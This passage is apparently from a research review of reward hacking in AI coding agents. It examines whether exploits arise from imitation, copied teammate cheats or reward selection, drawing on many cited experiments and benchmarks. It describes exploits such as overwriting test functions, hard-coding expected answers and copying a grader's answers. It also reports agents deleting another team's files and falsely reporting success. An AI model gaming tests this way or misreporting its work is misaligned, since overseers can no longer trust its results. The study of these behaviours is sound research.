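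Where a fix came from is also a separate question from why the agent looked for it. In one run, the agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq and failed because the installed copy already had the fix. It concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. The agent copied the patch, but it chose to look for it because of something it had just observed, which suggests decision-time search.

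In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes a more elaborate case. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out from the questions which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find and decode the answers online. Anthropic counted two successful attempts and 16 failures. This kind of copying is easier to investigate than copying from the training data, because the agent's commands and downloads are usually on record.

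### Knowing a strategy and selecting it

Finding the strategy in the training data would explain how the model could know about it, but not why the model used it. The same data describe many other things the model could have done, including the honest solution, so something still had to make this strategy more likely than the rest.

Markus Zijlstra thinks Cicero learned from human players to apologize for a missed message. Dharna and colleagues credit Cicero's strategies to reinforcement learning, but Zijlstra's account suggests this one came from imitation. He adds that the excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it several times on the same player. If Cicero did repeat it to players who had stopped believing it, that also fits a copied phrase better than a calculated one.

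The excuse probably became common among people because other players accept it, so it was favoured by its consequences for human players. Cicero's own predictions may still have played a part. If the filter that blocked disadvantageous messages also checked the apologies, then Cicero learned the excuse by imitation but sent it only because its predicted effects were acceptable. Comparing Cicero's messages with those in the human games could help to settle this. If Cicero apologised after a silence about as often as people do, imitation would be enough to explain the apologies. If it apologised far more often, and mainly to players likely to forgive it, something besides imitation must have been selecting the message.

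In an Anthropic experiment from January 2025, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues changed a model's training documents and measured the effect on its behaviour. They used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model further on invented documents to teach it the claims they contain. One set of documents described Claude as always hacking its rewards when it can, and the other described it as never doing so. Both sets discussed reward hacking about equally often, and neither contained an example of a model doing it.

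On a range of office-style tasks, the largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 per cent to 9.1 per cent after the first set and fell to 3.5 per cent after the second. In a version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the rate rose from 4.1 per cent to 7.2 per cent after the first set and fell to 2.9 per cent after the second. One of the other models did not hack more after the first set, and another did not hack less after the second. Many of the hacks were mild, such as an exaggerated product review, and it was often unclear whether an answer counted as a hack.

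Tampering with tests is easier to recognise, and it stayed very rare. After brief training in how to format answers, the Haiku model that had read the first set tried to overwrite the function that graded its code in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for the model that had read neither set. Later, more realistic training brought the rate back to about zero.

These results show that reading about a behaviour can make a model more likely to engage in it, even without a demonstration to copy. They don't show that the model merely learned a technique, because the documents also stated that Claude is the kind of model that hacks and that hacking is the best way to earn reward. Either claim could have changed the model's behaviour. The experiment also used around 100 million tokens on this one subject, much more than ordinary training data would contain.

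Hu and colleagues then took models that later training had left reasoning very little about reward, and rewarded them for both honest solutions and hacks. All of the models began to hack more. Those that had earlier been trained on the pro-hacking documents also reasoned about reward much more often than the others, so the documents had a lasting effect that appeared only once the models were rewarded.

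*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues in November 2025, describes a larger experiment with the same two steps. The researchers first gave a pretrained model knowledge of particular exploits, through invented documents or its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those exploits earned full marks, and the model learned to use them. As Rogero notes, it also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

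That model's behaviour came from both imitation and selection in training. Its training data described the exploits, and the model used them more often during reinforcement learning as they earned reward. An investigator who examined only the training data or only the reinforcement learning would therefore miss part of the explanation.

Reward can do little to reinforce an exploit that a model never tries. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports attempts to use reward alone to teach two small open models, Qwen 3 8B and 14B, to hack. Across many versions of the training, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless their instructions told them to look for hacks.

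## Checking whether the strategy was copied from a similar exploit

A search of the training data can find nothing even when a model had a close example to follow. Suppose an agent reads a teammate's program that returns the wrong answer a faulty test expects. The agent then gets a different problem, also with a faulty test, and writes a program that returns the wrong answer expected there. Its code may not match any document, but the agent has still copied the general trick.

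To measure how much an exploit owes to an example, researchers can give an agent the same tasks with no example, with an example of the same exploit, and with an example of a different exploit. They should also include an example of honest work, in case examples of any kind change the behaviour. As an invented illustration, suppose the agent cheats 5 per cent of the time with no example or an honest one, 60 per cent with the same exploit in view, and 20 per cent with a different one. If an example never stops an agent that would otherwise have cheated, then:

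share of cheating due to the example = (rate with example − rate without) ÷ rate with example

Cheating rises from 5 per cent without an example to 60 per cent with an example of the same exploit, so the example accounts for (60 − 5) ÷ 60, or 92 per cent, of the cheating in that case. An example of a different exploit also raises cheating, by 15 points, so something more general than a technique must have carried over. The 5 per cent that occurs without any example needs another explanation.

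Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024). They put 20 worked examples in the prompt, many of which gamed the scoring, for example by flattering the user. When the examples included written reasoning, the model hacked much more on similar tasks but little more on dissimilar ones. Honest examples, in the prompt or in training, also raised the hacking rate in most settings, so comparing the hacking examples only with no examples would have exaggerated their effect.

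### A teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Their instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

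OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each teammate's code. In the first round, 33 per cent cheated, even though the record was empty and they had no teammate's code to copy. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence and an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

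These agents had no teammate's cheat to copy. They changed their behaviour after reading the sentence about what would be accepted, as they would if they were choosing by expected results. But they may also have read the sentence as permission to ignore the rule.

In later rounds, 94 per cent of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the example, because whether an agent saw a cheat depended on what its teammates had done with the same problem, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead others to cheat too.

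A later experiment avoided this difficulty by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained. The last column applies the formula above.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Share of cheating due to the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 54% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 71% |

So nearly half of gpt-5.6-luna's cheating would have happened without the example, while gpt-4.1 depended on it almost entirely.

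In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code rather than pasting what it had seen. Agents were also more likely to copy a cheat written by another agent (48 of 84 cases) than one written by the experimenters (11 of 84).

### Permission or method

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may make cheating seem permitted, because it shows what teammates do and what the system approves. It may also show how to cheat, because it is working code that passes a test no correct program can pass. Three experiments on gpt-5.6-luna allow a rough comparison of the two explanations.

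| What the agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no sentence about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Sentence about acceptance, no cheat | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cheat, with no label and no sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Cheat labelled accepted, no sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Cheat and sentence, no label | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Cheat labelled accepted, and sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

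The cheat and the sentence each produced a lot of cheating on their own. The cheat had the larger effect, which supports the idea that agents lacked a method, but the sentence had a large effect even when there was nothing to copy.

Vaid also tested changing only the cheat's label. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected from the start. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated.

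Under the permission explanation, an agent might reuse a trick labeled "accepted" because it predicts that the trick will be accepted again, which would suggest that it cares about consequences. It might also reuse the trick without predicting anything, because the label expresses approval and the agent has learned from human text to do what a group tolerates. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could tell the agent that the team approves of such code but that hidden tests will decide the final grade.

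Even if agents copied the method from the example, they may have used it for different reasons. They could run the visible tests before submitting, so some may have tried the copied trick, seen it pass and kept it. That would be decision-time search with a copied candidate. Others may have reproduced the trick without considering the result. Showing agents a cheat that fails when they run it would help distinguish these two cases, but none of the 17 experiments did so.

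Agents copied rejected cheats, which is evidence that many of them were not choosing whatever would be accepted. The copying is consistent with imitation, but also with trying to pass the visible tests, because the rejected code still passed them.

One experiment gives better evidence that agents respond to results. Agents whose record showed six honest teammates failing the faulty test cheated 14 per cent of the time, while agents with an empty record never cheated. The first group's record showed that honest work did not pass, but it contained no cheating to copy and no approval of cheating.

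Some agents may have copied the teammate's code because they assumed that the test was right and took the code as a clue to what the problem really required. When Vaid added a note admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent in gpt-4.1 and from 95 to 81 per cent in gpt-5.6-luna. The note may also have reduced copying by reminding agents of the rule.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told language models acting as purchasing assistants about another agent that had received a fine or escaped an audit. This information led to large failures to follow an environmental rule in all twelve models. The evidence is similarly ambiguous because a story about a peer that paid a fine is both a warning and an example of breaking the rule.

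### A new problem and a larger group

Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The second problem needed new code but the same kind of trick, so the experiment shows that cheating can carry over from one problem to another, but not whether one kind of exploit leads to a different kind.

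The effect almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In that case 39 per cent cheated, against 32 per cent in the comparison group. The models' weights did not change during these experiments, so whatever carried over must have been in the conversation, and it probably included the agent's own first cheat.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On one of the two problems, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. On the other, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The result therefore depends heavily on the problem, and most of the experiments used 17 or fewer. Every problem had the same kind of fault, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80 per cent of the agents were gpt-5.6-luna.

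### Models that do not copy

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. It probably understood the cheat but didn't copy it, because it had found the fault that made the cheat work. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, so the result may not apply to other Claude models.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different ranking. They gave 14 models reference programs that a teammate had written for other tasks and that had passed the tests. The teammate was a small model that had learned to hack through reward training. One version of the hack added a file that made the testing software report every test as passed. The other ended the testing process with a success code before any test could fail.

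With ten references, Claude Opus 4.7 used a hack in 85 per cent of its submissions after seeing the trick that adds a file, but in only 19 per cent after seeing the one that uses an exit command. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 per cent with both. Hu and colleagues suggest that the added file looks like ordinary test code, whereas an exit command has no obvious connection with the problem. Both tricks can earn full marks, so an agent that chose only by results should have used them about equally often. The large difference suggests that models partly copied what looked like normal code.

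GPT-5.5 behaved differently when its first attempt failed and it could try again after receiving the error report. With ten references from the first teammate, it then used a hack in about 25 per cent of cases. These problems were harder and allowed several attempts, which would raise the rate somewhat anyway. But the references had been there from the start, and the failures may have prompted the model to use them.

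An exploit can also spread through copying without any agent predicting its effects. If each agent sees *k* passing programs from the previous agent, and hacks are still rare among them, Hu and colleagues show that their share is multiplied at each step by roughly:

growth factor = k × (chance of using a hack after seeing one hacked program) ÷ (chance of passing honestly)

For example, suppose *k* is 5 and an agent that sees one hacked program uses the hack 10 per cent of the time. If honest work passes 80 per cent of the time, the factor is about 0.6 and the exploit dies out. If honest work passes only 25 per cent of the time, the factor is 2 and the exploit spreads. Only passing programs reach the next agent, so consequences select the exploit even if each agent only copies. This resembles Skinner's account of how practices spread in a culture.

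### Examples that enter through training

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues put the examples into a model's training instead of its prompt. The model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. It returns two files, one with the problem and its answer and the other with the test. It can cheat by rewriting the test or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

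Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from a stronger "teacher" model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these, or 1.2 per cent, had passed by cheating. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the whole set, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test.

Without the teacher's examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not, but when it was fine-tuned on the examples before the same reward training, it cheated in 96 per cent of cases. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the process, its cheating stayed near zero. A small number of cheating examples had given reward training a behaviour to strengthen. Llama 3.1 8B, however, hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the examples.

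The form of the exploit also suggests imitation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as the teacher sometimes had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reward alone, always changed the target. These are different models, so the examples may not be the only reason for the difference. A stronger test would train two copies of the same model on examples of different exploits and compare which exploits they use.

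Khalifa and colleagues then tried the trained models on the ordinary programming problems in HumanEval. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 per cent in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38 per cent after all the training. Here the models usually wrote the expected answers into their programs instead of rewriting the test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward.

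That is plausible, but the exploit was not new, because the original model already used it occasionally. The measure counts only solutions that pass, so it would also rise if the training made honest solutions less common. The new problems had the same two-file format and the same statement that only passing the test would earn a reward, so they were closer to the training task than the change of subject suggests. One model commented in its code, "We override the implementation to make the test pass", which resembles how it had described rewriting the test in the number game.

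### Exploits held back from training

EleutherAI tested transfer more directly by fine-tuning models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and then giving them tasks with 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25 per cent and Qwen fewer than 5 per cent. The two models were similarly able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS had become much more likely to use them unprompted. In general, fine-tuning made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked and added few new ones.

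Some of the new exploits closely resembled the old ones. A later EleutherAI post lists the types used in a similar experiment. In one training exploit, a secret word in a comment makes the grader skip its tests. One test exploit works the same way with a different word. Another is less similar, because the program has to inspect the running grader and take the expected answers from the grader's memory. Every problem also contained a hint about its grader's flaw, so a model could succeed by reading the hint, without discovering the flaw itself.

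In that experiment, GPT-OSS 20B's exploit rate on the test types rose from about 0.03 to 61 per cent during fine-tuning. Four types, including inspecting the grader's memory, did not appear until well into training. This could mean that exploits spread outwards from the examples, but these four were also generally more complicated. The secret-word exploit appeared once at the very start, before the examples could have had much effect, so it probably appeared early because it is easy. One line in the post lists the test problems as the training set, although EleutherAI elsewhere describes the two sets as separate. If that line is correct, the 61 per cent does not measure transfer.

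### How far is far enough

Copying can't fully explain an exploit if the example lacks the step that makes the exploit work. If an agent saw a teammate return the wrong answer that a faulty test expected, that example is enough to explain why the agent does the same on another problem, but not how it finds the expected answers in the grader's memory. The agent must have learned that step from other training, read it in a hint or worked it out, though the teammate's cheat may have given it the idea of looking for a flaw.

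Differences in subject matter are a poor measure of how far a strategy is from an earlier exploit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game code raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. Code tricks are useless for flattery, so the model cannot have copied the technique. But flattery is easy and was already common, so the model did not need to search for a new strategy. The training may have weakened a restraint on something the model could already do.

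A better test keeps the example exploit but changes the flaw in the grader. If the agent repeats the example's trick even though it no longer works, it is probably copying. If it switches to one that exploits the new flaw, it is using information from the new situation. The investigator should also remove any hint that names the flaw and check that the agent does not routinely use the new trick without the example.

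Models that have learned many exploits often fail this kind of test. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, using reward alone. When tested in unfamiliar settings after this training, the models hacked more often than before and sometimes found exploits the researchers had not expected, such as doing long calculations before a timer started.

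The models usually tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file that calculated the reward, which would have shown them how to exploit it. The few times they found the file, they exploited it successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive for reward would have raised hacking fairly evenly wherever it increased reward. Instead, hacking rose mostly in tasks that resembled the training or had an obvious score, so they think the models had learned a large collection of tricks.

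## Testing whether reward produced the exploits of coding agents

Yudelson and Ivanov think reward taught their models a collection of tricks. A claim like this is easier to test than a claim about internet text, because reinforcement learning on a small model takes little enough compute to rerun with only the reward changed. If an exploit becomes common when it is rewarded and stays rare when it isn't, the reward made it common.

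### What coding agents do, and how researchers detect it

Besides changing the tests or hard-coding their expected answers, a coding agent can cheat by copying answers it finds in its workspace. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to pick out certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands when done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 used two commands to list the directory, find an index that belonged to the grader, and copy the answers from it.

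*EvilGenie* checks for cheating on 154 hard programming problems using hidden tests, a comparison of the test files before and after each run, and a language model judge. A person reviews whatever these checks flag. The hidden tests wrongly flag legitimate programs that are too slow for the largest case. They also missed a shortcut in three Claude Code runs, because the problem's tests were badly chosen. Comparing the test files catches edits, but it also flags Google's agent for deleting test files after its solution had passed, which was probably tidying up. The language model was the most effective check. It judged whether an attempt was legitimate using only the problem and the final program, so it could not have detected a rewritten test script.

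Nine of the problems turned out to have faulty tests. Any pair of numbers with a certain property should solve one of them, but for an input of 1 the test accepts only (20250126, 1). The three commercial agents in the study cheated on between two and four of these nine. On the other 145 problems, they cheated between 0.7 and 2.1 per cent of the time. They often failed those problems without cheating, so failure alone was rarely enough to prompt it.

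*ImpossibleBench* makes every test faulty on purpose. No correct program can pass, so a pass proves that the agent used an exploit, and nobody has to judge its intentions. Thaman points out that this measures what a model does when honest work can't succeed, which may differ from what it does when honest work is merely slower. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can recognise when an agent uses one. This is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

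### How common cheating is now

The most recent comparison across developers is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

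| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of the models near the top is uncertain, though the gap between 4 and 60 per cent is clear. The tracker also counts behaviour other than tampering with tests. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

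Scenarios written to tempt an agent don't show how often exploits occur in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent removed a failing test that it had not managed to convert, then told the user that it had converted the tests.

These rates don't show what caused the cheating. Google's models alone range from 8 to 63 per cent, and they may differ in size, the tasks they trained on, how many of those tasks had loopholes and what Google did afterwards to discourage cheating.

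### Opening and closing the loophole

The standard explanation for coding agents' exploits is that reward produced them. NIST, the US standards agency, says that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent models from converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. To test whether reward produced a particular exploit, researchers need three versions of one model: the model before reinforcement learning, a copy trained on tasks where the exploit doesn't work, and a copy trained on the same tasks where it does. They then give all three the same new problems and count how often each attempts the exploit.

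| Source of the exploit | Before training | Trained, loophole closed | Trained, loophole open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training data | Common | Common | Common |
| Reinforcement learning in general | Rare | Common | Common |
| Reward for the exploit | Rare | Rare | Common |

People tend to leave out the copy of the model trained with the loophole closed. That copy matters because reinforcement learning makes a model better at programming and more persistent, and either change might lead to more cheating even if cheating had never been rewarded.

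The table has no row for decision-time search because it could produce several of these patterns. A model that already looked for the easiest way to pass would attempt the exploit in all three versions. If the model learned from the open loophole to look for weaknesses in its grader, only the last version would attempt it. The comparison can show that reward for the exploit mattered, but not whether it produced a habit or a search.

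### The overwritten test function

A comparison of this kind, published in December 2025, used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer, but it did not show the function or say that the model could replace it. With the loophole open, any run_tests() that the model wrote replaced the real one, and the model earned full marks if its code passed its own version.

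Training lasted 200 steps, with 256 answers per step, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. The results below are from 113 new problems.

| Model | Hacked | Correct, but also replaced the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 0% | About 0% |
| Trained, loophole closed | About 0% | About 0% |
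| Trained, loophole open | 79% | 14% |

The model found the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end of training it was trying to replace the tests in 93 per cent of its answers. Before training, hacks and attempted hacks made up 0.09 per cent of its answers. If that figure comes from ten answers to each of the 113 problems, it represents a single answer out of 1,130, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.5 per cent.

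A misreading of the instructions probably does not explain why the model learned to write its own run_tests() function. If the prompt's mention of run_tests() had seemed like a request to write one, the untrained model should have done so regularly, and it almost never did. The researchers also tried two clearer prompts. One explained that the test function should raise an error when an answer is wrong, so a function that passed everything could not be an innocent mistake about what tests do. The other made it clear that defining the function would override the official evaluation. The model still learned to hack within 200 steps with each prompt.

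However, with the more detailed explanation of the function, it hacked only about 21 per cent of the time. The original prompt's vagueness may have contributed to the 79 per cent, or the clearer prompt may only have slowed the discovery. Too few runs used these prompts to tell.

A further experiment left the loophole open and took away what it earned. When a perfect detector penalised every hack during training, hacking stayed at about zero. With a detector that was right 90 per cent of the time, one of the three runs took off and the average reached 15 per cent. In that run a hack that slipped through earned 3.5 points (3 for passing and 0.5 for correct formatting), while a hack that the detector caught kept only the 0.5. The average for a hack was therefore:

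0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest wrong answer earned 0.5. Hacking paid slightly better than failing, and that was enough for it to spread.

### Why hard problems favour the exploit

The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer with other answers to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one of the model's 16 answers is a hack that earns 3.5 points and the other 15 are honest failures that earn 0.5 each. The average is about 0.69, and the hack's advantage is just under 4. If eight of the other answers are instead correct and also earn 3.5, the hack's advantage falls to about 0.9. If all 15 are correct, the hack's advantage is zero because it earned no more than they did.

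A loophole is therefore most dangerous on problems that the model can't solve. Qwen 3 4B solved only about 20 per cent of its training problems at the start, so in many groups a hack would have scored higher than the other attempts.

The 14 per cent of answers that solved the problem and still replaced the tests could have come from either habit or planning. A correct answer doesn't need a rigged test, which suggests habit. But the model couldn't run its code before submitting it, so it couldn't be sure the answer was correct, and a planner would also have replaced the tests every time as insurance. The researchers had turned off Qwen 3's extended reasoning mode, so any weighing of options would have had to happen inside the network, where nobody looked for it.

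### Two large models with the same pretraining

Retraining a leading model with its loopholes closed would be very expensive, so outsiders look for existing models that approximate a controlled comparison. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

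V3 and R1-Zero both worked in a closed environment on tasks that took several steps, such as searching logs or building a machine-learning model. Every task had an honest solution. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. Each model did 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, for a total of 180 tasks. The published rates match 1 exploit for V3 and 25 for R1-Zero. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even if tasks in the same chain are not fully independent.

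In one run, R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, which confirmed that a model file existed but never opened it. R1-Zero then submitted an empty file with invented scores. It read the script first and fitted its submission to what the script checked, which suggests decision-time search, whatever reinforcement learning had contributed.

Thaman calls this a controlled observational comparison, not an experiment on reward alone, because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining. V3's example answers may have taught it to do every step of a task properly. If the base model they share would already have cheated 14 per cent of the time, the examples lowered V3's rate and reward did not change R1-Zero's. Testing the base model on the same tasks would help to settle this. There is also no copy of R1-Zero trained with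 loopholes closed, and the comparison doesn't establish that R1-Zero's training contained any exploits of this kind that could be rewarded.

Results from the other models in the study are also evidence against a simple link between reinforcement learning and cheating. Developers now typically use reinforcement learning on models that work with tools, yet cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. Cheating must also depend on what a model was rewarded for and what else it learned.

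Removing opportunities for exploits from the test environment, for instance by hiding the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 88 per cent without reducing the number of tasks solved. But this change was made after training had finished, so it can't show whether training produced the exploits.

### When hacking takes over a training run

Real training is less orderly than the simplified boat race, which suggested that a strategy ten times rarer at the start takes about ten times as long to become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, under 33 combinations of settings. Most of the settings used a loophole like the one above, in which the model can overwrite its tests. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the answers are hacks.

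How often a model hacked before training did not determine when its hacking rose during training. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the halfway point than models that had hardly hacked. The same starting model could also reach it much earlier or later depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem.

Hacking began earlier when the model gave more answers per problem, as expected if training can reward a hack only after the model happens to produce one. If 0.09 per cent of answers are hacks, a group of 16 answers has a 1.4 per cent chance of containing one, and a group of 64 has a 5.6 per cent chance. Hacking also began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when a hack that the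 model has already found has few correct answers to compete with. The way group advantage is calculated supports that explanation.

Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that replaces the network with three probabilities for each problem: that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it samples answers from those probabilities, calculates their advantages and adjusts the probabilities to match. It also adjusts those for other problems, because rewarding a hack on one problem makes hacks on others more likely. The researchers estimated the size of these effects from a few real runs.

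After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the median onset for the larger model under eight new settings with an average error of 11 per cent. Estimating the median from five real runs of the larger model under each setting gave an error of 24 per cent, because runs with identical settings differ so much. The simulator also helped choose problem orders that delayed the onset by an average of 97 per cent in real training.

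The simulator contains only behaviours that vary and rewards that change how often they recur. It has no representation of a plan, a goal or an understanding of the grader. Its success shows that the timing of a takeover, which can look like a sudden discovery, is not evidence of planning. The trained models may still plan, since a network could hack by planning while its probability of hacking rises at the predicted rate.

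### Does reward only amplify what was already there?

The untrained Qwen model already overwrote its tests in about one of every 1,100 answers, so reward may only have made this exploit more frequent rather than producing it.

Researchers have had the same argument about reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that during training on reward alone, R1-Zero had begun to stop in the middle of a solution and re-examine it, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Other researchers soon found that the base model did the same before any reinforcement learning.

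Later in 2025, Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem before and after such training. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

Suppose training with reward raises a model's chance of solving one problem on each attempt from 2 to 60 per cent, and lowers its chance on another from 1 to 0.01 per cent. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30 per cent of the problems on average and the base model 1.5 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model averages 96 per cent and the trained model 51 per cent, because the trained model still rarely solves the second problem.

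Critics replied that the result depends on how researchers train the model and what they count as success. A group at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Wen and colleagues objected that a base model with hundreds of attempts sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, trained models kept their lead over base models on competition mathematics. Yuan and colleagues taught a model individual operations on strings of text, then rewarded it for combining two of them, and it went on to combine more than two. Reward can apparently extend what a model can do when the new ability builds on skills the model already has.

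For the exploits of coding agents, amplification fits most of the evidence. At a hack rate of 0.09 per cent, a hack would appear about once every four steps, with 256 answers per step, so there would have been around 20 hacks to reward before hacking took over at 80 to 100 steps. At 0.002 per cent, the bottom of the plausible range, there would have been about one in the whole run, leaving little for reward to amplify.

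EleutherAI suspects that its Qwen 3 models were slow to learn hacking from reward because they tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. Its dataset spreads 26 kinds of exploit over about 750 problems. In the overwriting experiment, every problem had the same flaw, so each rewarded hack reinforced a strategy that worked on all of them. That difference may explain why the Qwen models in that experiment learned to hack so much faster than EleutherAI's.

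Reward can also amplify behaviour that starts out rare. In a second set of runs, Deng and colleagues showed the model a few example tests and gave full marks to any program that passed them. At first, most of the undeserved passes came from genuine but faulty attempts. Hard-coded answers were much rarer but eventually dominated. One such program returned the right number for three particular inputs and zero for everything else. Hard-coding the answers passes the examples every time, while a faulty attempt passes only when its faults don't affect them. If that is why hard-coding became dominant, reward reinforced the behaviour with the better average result rather than the one that was initially more common.

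This is selection by consequences in Skinner's sense. Natural selection helped make eyes common, though it didn't produce the mutations it favoured. For the Qwen model, reward made overwriting about 1,000 times more frequent. The copy trained with the loophole closed shows that this would not have happened if overwriting had earned nothing, so reward is the cause of the 93 per cent. The first few hacks must have had another cause, such as examples in the earlier training data or a slip in generating text, but we can't tell which by comparing open and closed loopholes.

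Reward therefore did not invent this exploit. Reward can be said to invent a strategy only if the starting model almost never produces the whole strategy. Suppose an exploit needs three steps, each of which the model takes independently once in 1,000 answers. All three would occur together once in a billion answers, so training that rewarded only the finished exploit would almost certainly never find it. If each step earned some reward, training could make the steps common one after another, as the agents in hide-and-seek had to learn to use ramps before they could ride on boxes. The exploit here, overwriting a test function, takes only one step and earns full reward at once.

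## Changing the consequences to see whether the behaviour follows

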